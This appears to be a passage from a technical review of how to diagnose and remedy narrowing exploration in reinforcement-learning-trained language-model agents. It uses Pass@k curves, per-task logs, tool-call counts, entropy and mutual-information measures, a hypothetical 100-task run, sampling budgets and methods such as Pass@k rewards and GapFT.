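*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) offers a check that doesn't need a judge. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 64, half the weight falls on values of τ below about 1.1%. Setting τ at 5% would exclude most one-off guesses, but it would also exclude the rare genuine solutions that narrowing removes first, so Cover@τ can't replace Pass@k here.

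A coding agent is less likely to succeed by luck when its patch must pass a good set of tests. A search agent can guess the answer, as Zhai and colleagues' SFT model probably did on many comparison questions. The simplest check for guessing is to turn off the search tool. Someone can also read the successful trajectories for the few tasks that determine which model scores higher at large k.

### Agents that stop using their tools

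When exploration narrows, Pass@k falls while Pass@1 holds steady or rises. If both fall, the agent may have broken down altogether, as Chen and colleagues' Sokoban agent did under GRPO.

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with 2 billion parameters using GRPO, either directly or after SFT. Late in the direct run, the agent stopped searching and answered every question in a single turn. It averaged 23.3% on seven question sets, compared with 46.1% for the agent that had SFT first. These scores come from greedy decoding, so they don't show what happened to Pass@k. Zhang and colleagues also give no score for the agent before either kind of training, so we can't tell whether the direct run made it worse or just failed to improve it.

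The score alone can make a breakdown look mild. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) followed a system with a separately trained searcher on 1,000 fixed questions:

| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that gave an answer | 64.8% | 78.8% | 49.9% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Correct answers | 27.0% | 30.9% | 26.0% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| Runs without a search | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |

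Between steps 300 and 400 the system stopped searching, but accuracy fell by only about four points because it could answer some questions from memory. A team that tracked only the share of runs with an answer would have seen a large improvement. Pass@k could fall much more at large k, because extra attempts without searching hardly help when a question needs a search, as Zhai and colleagues found with two-step questions.

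Logging the number of tool calls per attempt exposes the problem quickly. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026), calls per question dropped from 3.0 to 1.0 within 50 training steps, and the paper reports this pattern across four seeds. Model size can also matter. *CARE-PO* (2026) compares its own way of limiting tool calls with an earlier method, OTC-PO. OTC-PO reduced a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300, but it didn't do this to models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

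Fewer tool calls aren't always a fault, however. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained an agent to answer spatial questions about images, with optional image tools. Tool use fell from around 20% early in training to about 2%, while accuracy rose steadily to 59.2%. The agent apparently didn't need the tools for those questions. To distinguish this from a harmful drop in tool use, an evaluator needs some tasks that are impossible without a tool.

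The agent may also still know how to use its tools but no longer write the calls correctly. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces one breakdown to the special tokens that mark where a tool call begins and where a message ends. Training made these tokens too probable, and the model combined them wrongly until it usually opened a call and then immediately ended the message. The paper concludes that the model had not fully lost the underlying skill. A Pass@k near zero would be misleading in such a case, so the log should record how many calls the software couldn't read.

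The team should rule out a broken environment before blaming the policy. A search server that is down or a code sandbox that fails to start lowers both Pass@1 and Pass@k even if the model has not changed. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports this check for a coding agent whose reward on held-out tasks had fallen from 0.230 to 0.014 in 29 steps. Set-up failures affected at most 1.6% of attempts between steps 17 and 28, and they appeared more than ten steps after the breakdown had begun.

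### What entropy and reward spread miss

After ruling out these causes, the evaluator still needs direct evidence that the agent's attempts have become less varied. Most teams already log entropy and the spread of rewards within a group of attempts.

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues found that both often became unstable before performance dropped. They call the failure an "Echo Trap" because the agent keeps repeating reasoning that earned a reward earlier. In one FrozenLake run, the standard deviation of the rewards fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In a Sokoban run, the two fell together near step 10, too late for the standard deviation to be a useful warning.

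A smaller reward spread is ambiguous, though. For success-or-failure rewards, the standard deviation is about 0.3 whether the agent succeeds 90% or 10% of the time. The FrozenLake agent was performing almost perfectly when its spread fell. High entropy is also ambiguous. Entropy declined steadily in a healthy run but jumped or moved erratically in some failing runs, so high entropy may only mean that the output has become noise.

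Entropy can also look healthy while the agent ignores its task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They split the total variety of an agent's reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is everything the agent has seen before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning. Ordinary entropy tracks H(Z | X), the variety of reasoning among attempts at the same input. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input.

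Suppose an agent has four equally common tasks and four stock paragraphs of reasoning. If it picks a paragraph at random regardless of the task, H(Z | X) is 1.39 nats and I(X; Z) is zero. If it always writes the paragraph that suits the task, with a different paragraph for each task, H(Z | X) is zero and I(X; Z) is 1.39 nats. The total entropy H(Z) is 1.39 nats in both cases, but the reasoning depends on the task only in the second.

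*RAGEN-2* estimates the mutual information by computing the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in its batch, then counting how often the reasoning is most probable under its own prompt. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the input would match its own prompt 1.6% of the time. The best version of this estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

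They trace template collapse to groups in which all attempts score about the same. Such groups provide little information about the task, but the entropy bonus and the penalty for moving away from an earlier model still apply. Because neither term depends on the task, they push the agent towards generic reasoning.

Mutual information can also miss problems. Reasoning that merely copies the board into its first sentence would be easy to match to its prompt. More importantly for Pass@k, an agent that has settled on one good route for each task has low entropy and high mutual information. Wang and colleagues call this "compressed reasoning" and describe it as faithful to the input but too deterministic. An agent that has narrowed could look exactly like this, so high mutual information does not rule out narrow exploration.

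### Variety in the actions

All of these measures mainly capture reasoning, which makes up most of what an agent writes, but the environment responds only to actions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, point out that an agent can reason in many ways and still take the same action, so they measure the entropy of the action tokens alone.

On ALFWorld, the entropy of the agent's actions was lower when it reasoned before acting, an effect called "exploration contraction". With GRPO, an agent of 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 72.8% of the time with reasoning and 83.6% without it. With PPO, the rates were 64.6% with reasoning and 61.4% without it, so less varied actions don't always mean worse results.

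Action entropy can also miss variety. An agent might decide in its reasoning to search the kitchen in half its attempts and the garage in the other half, then act accordingly. Given that reasoning, the action is certain and its entropy is zero, even though the agent explores both rooms across attempts. To detect this variety, an evaluator has to compare actions across separate attempts at the same task, as Zhai and colleagues did by counting distinct search sequences.

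A similarity score can also match two wordings of the same search, which a plain count of distinct sequences would treat as different. *ModalSearcher* counts a search as a repeat only if both its query and its results closely match those of another search. *ModalSearcher* applies this rule within single attempts, but the rule could also be used to compare two attempts at one task. Two agents that phrase a query differently but read the same pages would then count as having done the same thing.

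Even a perfectly accurate similarity score doesn't show whether the variety among trajectories is useful. An agent that moves at random in Sokoban produces very different trajectories, but many of them get the box stuck. Chen and colleagues' SPA agents would seem to have explored less if judged by the total number of states they visited, even though they reached more of the states on a path to success and their Pass@8 rose.

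The most informative measure to use alongside Pass@k is therefore the number of distinct states on a path to success that the agent reaches in k attempts at a task. Random wandering adds little to this count, and the wording of the agent's reasoning doesn't affect it. If the count and Pass@k both fall while Pass@1 holds steady, the agent has probably stopped trying routes that used to work. If Pass@k falls but the count doesn't, the agent still reaches these states but fails afterwards, which suggests a token limit, a badly written answer or a fault in the verifier.

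In a small grid game, a program can find these states by searching every sequence of moves. Other tasks need a substitute, such as checking whether a search agent retrieved the paragraph with the evidence or a coding agent opened the file with the bug. Even a rough substitute helps. For example, Zhai and colleagues' agent learned to answer five two-step questions through training, and on all five the base model had already found the right first paragraph. It had reached a useful state but couldn't use what it found.

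## Diagnosing a training run step by step

To tell whether a run is narrowing, a team needs the number of successes on each task at each checkpoint, and it has to start collecting these before training begins. The steps, in order:

1. Set aside a fixed set of tasks that the agent never trains on, and a second set from an environment the model knows less well.
2. Sample the base model on both sets.
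3. At each checkpoint, run the same number of attempts and log the successes per task.
4. Plot Pass@k against k, with one curve per checkpoint.
5. Split the tasks by the base model's success rate.
6. List the tasks gained and lost.
7. Repeat the comparison at several turn limits.
8. Read a sample of trajectories.

### Before training starts

The reward in the training log can't replace a held-out set, because every batch contains different tasks. In Zhai and colleagues' run, each batch held only two questions with eight attempts at each, and the share of successful attempts fluctuated between zero and 94%. That share showed no trend over the last 150 steps, while the agent came to cover three more of the held-out two-step questions. That gain is small enough to be luck, but even a real gain would have been hard to see in the training log.

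The less familiar environment matters because a team that tested only household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop) would have missed the narrowing that the same training method caused in Chen and colleagues' grid games. However, the agents narrowed in games they had trained on, and the Sokoban agent kept its Pass@8 on FrozenLake, which it had never practised. If a run mixes several environments, the extra set should therefore come from the least familiar one in the mix. If the run has only one environment, an outside set can show only whether damage spreads.

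The team should run two separate batches of attempts with the base model, one to sort tasks by difficulty and one to serve as the baseline, for the reason Duan's study showed. It should also choose its main k before it sees any results. A sensible k is the number of attempts the finished agent will get, or the group size in training.

Some engineers also use the base model's results to decide whether to train at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, advises improving the SFT data first if Pass@64 is less than 1.5 times Pass@1, because extra attempts then solve few additional tasks for reinforcement learning to learn from. This rule of thumb isn't based on an experiment, and it fails for strong models. When Pass@1 is above two thirds, 1.5 times Pass@1 is more than 100%, so no model can reach the threshold.

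### An invented run with 100 tasks

The following training run is hypothetical. All tasks in a group have the same true success rate, and the team attempts each task 64 times.

| | Tasks | Step 0 | Step 400 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Medium | 30 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Hard | 20 | 2% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Never solved | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Pass@1** | | 23.4% | 42.0% | 44.1% |
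| **Pass@8** | | 59.9% | 75.0% | 65.8% |
| **Pass@32** | | 78.5% | 86.1% | 72.9% |

Pass@1 and Pass@32 both rise until step 400. Over the last 600 steps, Pass@1 gains two more points while Pass@32 drops by thirteen. A team that watched only Pass@1 would see slow but steady progress and probably let the run continue.

The final checkpoint has a higher Pass@k than the base model up to k = 17 and a lower one from k = 18. It beats the step-400 checkpoint only at k = 1. With two attempts per task, it scores 50.9% and the step-400 checkpoint scores 55.7%.

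At k = 8, the final agent scores six points higher than the base model but nine points lower than it did at step 400. Comparing it only with the base model would hide that drop, so each new checkpoint needs to be compared with the best earlier checkpoint as well as with the base model at step 0.

Liu also proposes reporting the number of times the two curves cross and the "price", which is the largest loss in Pass@k at any k. Both can be calculated from the per-task success rates. For the last 600 steps here, the price is 14 points, at about k = 50. With real logs, the largest of many noisy differences is partly due to chance, so the price is better as a description than as a test.

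### Which tasks changed

Between steps 400 and 1,000, gains on the easy tasks raised overall Pass@1 by 6.0 points, while losses on the medium and hard tasks lowered it by 3.0 and 0.9 points. Nearly all of the loss in Pass@32 came from the hard tasks. The success rate on the medium tasks also fell, from 30% to 20%, but this had little effect on Pass@32 because an agent with a 20% success rate almost never fails 32 times in a row.

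With 64 attempts per task at each checkpoint, the team would expect to find about 14 hard tasks that the agent solved at step 400 but not at step 1,000, and probably none that it solved only at step 1,000. At step 1,000 the agent still solves these 14 tasks once in 200 attempts, so it would solve about four of them if given another 64 attempts at each. The team should therefore rerun such tasks before concluding that the agent can no longer solve them.

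Sorting tasks by the base model's results is also imprecise. If the base model had a 2% success rate on each of the 20 hard tasks, it would fail all 64 attempts on five or six of them. Those tasks would go into the never-solved group, and later successes on them could be mistaken for breakthroughs.

The base model's success rate is also a weak predictor of which tasks will improve. For the two base models studied, Duan found rank correlations of only 0.19 and 0.29 between success rate and average gain on problems the base model rarely solved. Gains in one earlier training run predicted gains in a new run better, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. It helps to keep per-task logs from earlier runs of the same base model and compare new losses with them.

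A list from one run is still partly specific to that run. In Duan's data, effects common to all the runs explained 28% and 36% of the variation in a single run's gains, and sampling noise explained 5% and 7%. The rest, well over half, differed from run to run. If the team trained again with different data or a different algorithm, the new agent might lose different tasks.

### Turn limits and trajectories

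The comparison needs at least two turn limits, the one planned for real use and a much tighter one, because an agent can improve at one and get worse at the other, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did. Zhu and colleagues also calculated the highest score any agent could reach at each limit, which shows how much of a low score is due to tasks that can't be solved in so few turns.

As a shortcut, one can run every attempt at the longest limit and count how many had succeeded by turn 5, turn 10 and so on, but only if the agent behaves the same way whatever the limit. Zhai and colleagues' base model apparently behaved differently under different limits.

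The most useful trajectories to read are pairs in which an earlier checkpoint succeeds at a task and a later checkpoint fails at it. Mehta and colleagues read coding trajectories in pairs, although they concentrated on tasks that the trained model had newly solved. Their figures also show that a failed run can be close to succeeding. On DeepSWE, 84% of the base model's 83 failed runs kept every existing test passing, and the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. A common fault was building most of the feature but omitting a requirement. An agent that stops solving a task for this reason has started missing a detail, which is a different problem from abandoning a strategy.

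The opening turns are the most important to read closely, because Zhu and colleagues found that their trained agent chose slightly worse actions than the base model early in a trajectory and better ones only later. If nearly all the later attempts at a lost task open with the same action, and the earlier successes opened with a different one, the agent has probably narrowed. Something else has gone wrong if the later attempts reach the same point as the earlier successes and then fail.

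*Reach or Solve?* (2026) describes a direct test of this, called checkpoint handoff. One checkpoint acts until it reaches some state, and another continues from an exact copy of that state. In the invented run, the step-400 agent could play the first few turns of a lost task and hand over to the step-1,000 agent. If the later agent succeeds, it can still finish the task but no longer reaches that state on its own. On ALFWorld, the method showed that reinforcement learning had improved the agent's ability both to reach useful states and to finish from them. The method needs an environment that the team can copy exactly, which is easy for a text game and hard for a live website.

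### Five patterns and what to do about them

"Up" and "down" in this table mean a change larger than the noise in a paired comparison, and "flat" means anything smaller.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | The agent solves more tasks, or finishes more attempts within the limits | Finishing rate, lost tasks, a tighter turn limit | Continue |
| Pass@1 up, Pass@k flat | Better reliability on familiar tasks, no room left at this k, or gains and losses that cancel | Gained and lost tasks, a harder task set | Continue if there are few losses |
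| Pass@1 up, Pass@k down | Narrowing, lower entropy at an unchanged temperature, or longer attempts that hit a limit | Several temperatures, finishing rate, new attempts at lost tasks | Use the later checkpoint only for single attempts at the same kind of task. Otherwise go back to the earlier one and change the training |
| Both down | An agent that has stopped using its tools or writes unreadable calls, or a broken environment | Tool calls per attempt, environment errors, a rerun of the base model | Stop, then repair the fault or return to the last healthy checkpoint |
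| Pass@k up, Pass@1 flat | New but unreliable solutions, lucky guesses, or more random output | Successful attempts at gained tasks, a test without tools | Continue, and see whether Pass@1 follows |

Ordinary training in Chen and colleagues' grid games produced each of the first four patterns, depending on the model and the game. Zhai and colleagues' search agent came closest to the fifth pattern, on two-step questions.

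A flat Pass@k is easy to misread. The 3-billion-parameter Sokoban agent, whose Pass@8 barely moved, may have become more reliable on the boards it could already solve, or it may have learned to solve new boards while losing the ability to solve others. Distinguishing these cases requires a per-task log.

When Pass@1 and Pass@k both fall, a quick first check is to rerun the base model on a few tasks. If its score has dropped too, the problem is in the environment.

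The finishing rate is worth checking even when the result looks good, because a token limit can hide a loss as well as create one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR with its base model on 1,000 problems at three token limits. The paper covers the same experiments as the earlier kernel paper. At about 8,000 tokens, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 64. At 16,000 the curves crossed, but not convincingly, and at 32,000 the crossover passed the strict test. At the lowest limit, the base model ran out of tokens in 31% of its attempts, against 12% for DeepScaleR, so the limit had lowered the base model's results more.

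### When narrowing matters

Narrowing is acceptable in a finished product that gets one attempt at each task, provided the tasks stay the same. In the hypothetical run, that product should use the step-1,000 checkpoint, which is two points better on Pass@1. A product that can check its own answers and try again should use the step-400 checkpoint.

The choice also depends on the mix of tasks. If customers started sending 20 more medium tasks and 20 fewer easy ones, the step-400 agent would have the higher Pass@1, at 32.0% against 29.1%. This is a reason to avoid a narrowed agent, even in a single-attempt product, if the tasks are likely to change.

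Pass@k is nearly irrelevant for agents that can't undo their first attempt, such as those that move money or edit a live database. The team should test these agents' individual actions directly.

Narrowing is a much bigger problem if training will continue. If the invented run's training tasks resemble its test tasks, 66% of the groups of eight attempts at a hard task contain no success at step 400, and 96% contain none at step 1,000. By then, the hard tasks have almost stopped contributing to the updates.

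A checkpoint with a high Pass@1 can be a poor starting point for further training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* compared GRPO runs that started from different stages of SFT on a 3-billion-parameter coding model. The SFT checkpoint with the highest Pass@1 was the worst starting point with every random seed. Its best Pass@10 during GRPO was 32.5 points below the 80.6% reached from a checkpoint with only one pass of SFT.

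*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) studied the question on a larger scale, with hundreds of mathematics models of up to 12 billion parameters. For the Llama and Mistral models, it ranked the SFT checkpoints by Pass@1 and by Pass@64, then compared each ranking with Pass@1 after reinforcement learning. The rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.78 for Pass@1 and 0.92 to 0.98 for Pass@64. Pass@64 is therefore the better guide for choosing a starting checkpoint, even for a team that cares only about the final Pass@1. Qwen3 models were an exception, because they ended up at about the same level whatever SFT they had received.

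In both experiments, SFT caused the narrowing before reinforcement learning began. The experiments don't directly show that a checkpoint that narrowed halfway through reinforcement learning is just as bad to continue training from, although it would have the same shortage of successes to learn from.

### What the checks cost and how to sample less

The full procedure requires many trajectories. For the invented run, making 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks with three checkpoints takes 19,200 trajectories. Adding a second task set of the same size and running both sets at three turn limits raises the total to 115,200.

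This is practical for a small search agent. Zhai and colleagues' evaluation took about 8 GPU-hours, a seventh of the training time. By their settings, it involved roughly 280,000 attempts, but these were short, and the software could run many in parallel.

Sampling many attempts per task is harder with coding agents because each attempt can be long. Mehta and colleagues' base model took a median of 150 steps per task on DeepSWE. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster agent training, used only five attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified at each checkpoint and reported Pass@1 and Pass@5. Even that requires 2,500 trajectories per checkpoint, and an agent that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all five attempts about nine times out of ten.

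A team can save compute by sampling only a few attempts per task at most checkpoints. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026), which trained agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, used eight attempts per task for learning curves and 64 to measure coverage before GRPO. In the invented run, eight attempts would have been enough to detect the decline, because the nine-point fall in Pass@8 after step 400 is nearly three times its sampling error. The team could then sample 64 attempts per task at the three checkpoints that matter.

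Halving the larger number of attempts may also be safe. Zhai and colleagues discarded half of their 64 attempts at random and recomputed Pass@k for k up to 16. The averages changed by a mean of about half a point and by two points at most. This check doesn't cover Pass@64, which can't be measured with 32 attempts.

Attempts at easy tasks are mostly wasted at large k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, worked out the ideal allocation for an evaluator who already knows each task's success rate p. The number of attempts at a task should be proportional to

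√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1))

which is largest when p = 1/(2k). For Pass@32 that is a success rate of 1.6%. At step 0 of the invented run, each hard task would get about 6.5 times as many attempts as a medium one, and the easy tasks would get almost none.

The base model's sorting batch gives a rough idea of the true rates, which nobody knows in advance. The team could fix eight attempts for each easy task, 32 for each medium one and 64 for each of the rest, which halves the number of trajectories per checkpoint from 6,400 to 3,200. Pass@8 can stand in for Pass@32 on the easy tasks, which lowers the result by less than 0.2 points here. These numbers have to stay fixed, because the counting formula is no longer unbiased if the team adds attempts to a task after the first ones fail.

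Kazdan and colleagues use earlier results to decide which tasks to sample next, and keep sampling those that look hardest. They then fit a smooth distribution of success rates (a beta distribution) to all the counts, accounting for unequal numbers of attempts, and compute Pass@k from the fit. This method predicted Pass@k at large k better than earlier methods did, but on real datasets they couldn't separate the benefit of the sampling from that of the fit.

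Once there are enough attempts to compute the largest k of interest, the money is better spent on more tasks. Yang's crossover paper splits the variance of an estimated difference in Pass@k into two parts:

(variation between tasks + sampling noise within tasks) / number of tasks

Adding tasks reduces both the noise within tasks and the noise from the choice of tasks, while adding attempts per task reduces only the first. Even with unlimited attempts, the thirteen-point loss in the invented run would have a 95% margin of error of about five points, because the run has only 100 tasks.

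Thirty problems are too few to detect a modest difference between two models at any k, so the usual practice of using a larger k on small benchmarks does not solve this problem. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), for example, used k = 128 for contest sets of 30 and 83 problems and k = 16 for sets of 500, because very hard problems need more attempts to show what a model can reach.

If k attempts per task are too many to run, Pass@k can be estimated from fewer by fitting a distribution to the tasks' success rates. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a mixture of up to four beta distributions and checks the results against 80 attempts per task. With ten attempts per task, this method estimated the average of Pass@1 to Pass@60 with an error of 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for the shortcut of plugging in each task's observed success rate. On a contest with 30 problems and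 five attempts at each, the method's intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. The paper recommends the ordinary counting formula whenever there are at least k attempts per task.

These fits are poorly suited to diagnosing narrowing. Most of the drop in Pass@k at large k comes from tasks with success rates near zero. With five or ten attempts per task, the log contains hardly any successes on those tasks at either checkpoint, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Tironi and colleagues also tested their method only on reasoning benchmarks, not on agents, and the team can't use a fitted curve to choose which tasks to rerun or which trajectories to read.

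## Choosing a remedy when Pass@k falls

The right remedy depends on why the agent stopped solving some tasks and how often it still solves them. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, training can reinforce that success, but if all of 1,000 attempts fail, there is almost nothing for even a better update rule to reinforce.

| What the logs show | What to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tasks come back at a higher temperature | Different sampling settings, with no retraining | Less reliable single attempts |
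| Entropy drops early and attempts look alike | A looser update rule | More random mistakes |
| Easy tasks improve while rarely solved ones get worse | A reward for Pass@k, or more training on the rarely solved tasks | A smaller gain in Pass@1 |
| Whole groups of attempts fail | Hints, easier versions or partial credit | Work on each task |
| Pass@k falls only under a tight turn limit | Training with varied limits, as in BudgetMix | Little gain at the full limit |
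| The agent misunderstands its environment | Teaching it the rules first, as in SPA | A source of true states |
| Pass@k peaked some time ago | The checkpoint from the peak | Lower Pass@1 |

### Loosening the update rule

PPO and GRPO limit how far one batch of attempts can raise a token's probability. In the usual setting, the incentive ends once the token is 20% more probable than when the agent sampled it. A token at 90% can therefore reach 100%, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. "Clip higher" raises the upper limit and leaves the lower limit unchanged. With an upper limit of 28%, a token that gains the maximum in every batch rises from 1% to 50% in 16 batches instead of 22.

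In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of GRPO on agents that use tools to solve mathematics problems. The conservative version kept the ordinary clipping. The other two raised the upper clipping limit and penalized very long answers, but differed in whether the update gave equal weight to every token or to every attempt. The length penalty starts shortly before the token limit and grows steadily to −1. With a limit of 20,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, an 18,000-token answer would lose half a point.

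The conservative version kept Pass@32 low, while the looser versions raised both Pass@32 and average success. The best average success was 70.93% on AIME 2024 and 68.13% on AIME 2025, compared with 54.7% and 40.93% for the conservative version. Each contest has only 30 problems, but the 27-point gap on AIME 2025 equals about eight problems.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the clipping, because the looser versions also had the length penalty, which can raise both numbers by getting more attempts to finish. Yu and colleagues also blame the usual penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. That penalty may do less harm when the reference is updated periodically, as in ProRL. To find out which change helped, a team has to make one change at a time.

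The reward also included an unusual bonus of 0.1 per tool call, up to a cap. Failed attempts with different numbers of calls therefore got different scores, so even a group with no successes could produce an update that favoured more tool calls, whether or not they helped.

More varied training data also kept entropy higher. An agent trained on a varied dataset exceeded 50% average success on AIME 2025 within 150 steps, compared with 220 steps for one trained only on mathematics problems. The agent learned faster with varied data, but its coverage did not necessarily widen.

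The examples used for SFT before reinforcement learning made a larger difference. A 4-billion-parameter model reached a Pass@32 of 72.9% on AIME 2025 after SFT on complete, real tool-use trajectories, and 22.2% after SFT on written solutions with tool calls pasted in. The comparison doesn't include the model before SFT, so it's unclear whether the real trajectories widened its coverage or the pasted ones reduced it.

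More entropy helps only up to a point, because randomness also produces mistakes. In the earlier example of a coding agent with two strategies, suppose a looser update keeps the agent choosing strategy A 80% of the time instead of 99%. Each attempt now takes ten turns, and the extra randomness sometimes causes a mistake that ruins the attempt:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed agent, no random mistakes | 79.4% | 81.5% |
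| Looser agent, no random mistakes | 68.0% | 96.6% |
| Looser agent, 5% chance of a mistake per turn | 40.7% | 92.4% |
| Looser agent, 10% chance | 23.7% | 82.9% |
| Looser agent, 20% chance | 7.3% | 44.2% |

When the chance of a mistake reaches 10% per turn, the benefit of extra variety barely outweighs the harm from mistakes even at k = 8, and Pass@1 falls sharply. In longer tasks, this happens at a lower mistake rate. Yu and colleagues found that higher entropy mattered most for weaker models, so the right amount has to be found by testing the model in question.

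### Rewarding the best of k attempts

If ordinary training lowers Pass@k because it rewards only single attempts, an obvious response is to reward Pass@k itself. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin et al., 2025) does this by splitting the attempts at a problem into groups of k. If any attempt in a group succeeds, every attempt in that group scores 1, so a failed attempt isn't penalized when another in its group succeeds.

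This simple version uses many attempts and rewards some failed ones only because they were grouped with a successful one. Another version needs fewer attempts because it draws many overlapping groups from the same set and adds up the weights each attempt receives across its groups. With 32 attempts per problem, it did better than the simple version and nearly as well as the simple version did with 128.

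The third version replaces the random groups with an exact average over all possible ones. If m of N attempts failed, the average group score is

R = 1 − C(m, k) / C(N, k)

which is the counting formula for Pass@k. The standard deviation of the group scores is σ = √(R(1 − R)). A successful attempt belongs only to successful groups, so its weight is (1 − R)/σ. A failed attempt belongs to some groups in which everything else failed too, and these make up a share f = C(m−1, k−1) / C(N−1, k−1) of its groups. Its average weight is therefore (1 − R − f)/σ.

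For eight attempts and k = 4, the weights compare with those of ordinary GRPO as follows:

| Successes in 8 | GRPO, each success / failure | Pass@4 reward, each success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |

GRPO gives the most weight to tasks with four successes out of eight attempts. The Pass@4 reward gives about twice as much weight to a task with one success as to a task with four. It gives no weight to tasks with five or more, because every group of four attempts then includes a success.

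Yang Yu, who proved the earlier result about exploration collapse, describes a related method by Walder and Karkhanis (2025), *Pass@k Policy Optimization*. It also treats the attempts as a set, and it estimates the gradient of Pass@k without bias. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. For one task with success rate p, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chain rule gives

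∇Pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

For k = 8, the factor multiplying ∇p is 7.5 when the success rate p is 1%, 3.8 when p is 10% and 0.06 when p is 50%. The factor equals 1 when p is about 26%, which is also where the gap between Pass@8 and Pass@1 is widest.

### Yang Yu's objection

Yang Yu argues from this formula that Pass@k is a good diagnostic but a poor training objective. On any single task, the gradient of Pass@k points in the same direction as the gradient of Pass@1 and differs only in length, so using Pass@k as the reward gives the agent no information about new ways to solve the task.

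The factor is also largest where it is least useful. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the formula multiplies the gradient by almost eight, but 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. The estimated gradient for those groups is zero, so multiplying it has no effect. Once the agent is reliable, the factor falls to nearly zero and the extra attempts are wasted.

Both points are correct for a single task, but training adds up the gradients of many tasks, so changing their relative lengths changes the direction of the sum. In the two-strategy example, the Pass@1 gradient always pushes the policy toward strategy A, because A fixes 80% of the bugs. The Pass@k gradient for k = 2 pushes toward A only until the agent picks it 80% of the time, and toward B above that. The policy would settle at 80% instead of narrowing further.

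The choice of k therefore matters. With k = 8, the agent would settle at picking A 55% of the time. Pass@8 would rise to 99.7%, but Pass@1 would fall from 56.0% before training to 53.0%. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Barakat and colleagues that Pass@k objectives can lower Pass@1 in real models too, through conflicts between tasks.

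Chen, Qin and colleagues didn't see that loss. In their ordinary run, Pass@1 rose and then stagnated, while Pass@k rose only slightly. With the group reward, Pass@k kept rising and Pass@1 improved too. Training a model for Pass@k, followed by ordinary training, also improved its Pass@1. On a set of puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

These results contradict the claim that reweighting can't help. But Pass@k hadn't fallen in the ordinary run, so they don't show that the method repairs a run whose exploration has narrowed, and they come only from single-turn reasoning problems. The other half of the objection still holds, because the top row of the table is zero under both rewards. A task with no successes therefore needs a different remedy.

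### Learning from the gap

If Pass@k is high and Pass@1 is low, the model already produces correct solutions, but too rarely. Liu, Qian and Chen use SFT to make them more common. They give a model one greedy attempt and eight sampled attempts at each training problem. Their method, GapFT, keeps only the problems that the greedy attempt failed and at least one sampled attempt solved, and trains the model on the shortest correct answer to each.

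They tested GapFT on two sets of multiple-choice logic questions. Training on 3,190 problems chosen by GapFT raised Llama 3.1 8B's greedy success rate on one set from 50.3% to 62.6%. Training on the same number drawn at random from the 9,429 problems it had solved gave 60.3%, and training on all 9,429 gave 65.9%. GapFT beat random selection for all three models on both sets, by an average of 1.6 points, but only one of the six differences exceeded the margin of error.

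GapFT works only if sampling solves questions that greedy decoding fails. For Qwen2.5-7B, these made up only about 2% of the test questions, and greedy success on the two test sets rose by just 0.3 points after GapFT.

Most of the benefit came from problems the model solved within the first few samples. Problems that took more samples added nothing overall, perhaps because more of their correct answers were guesses. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. Training on reference answers to problems the model never solved lowered accuracy.

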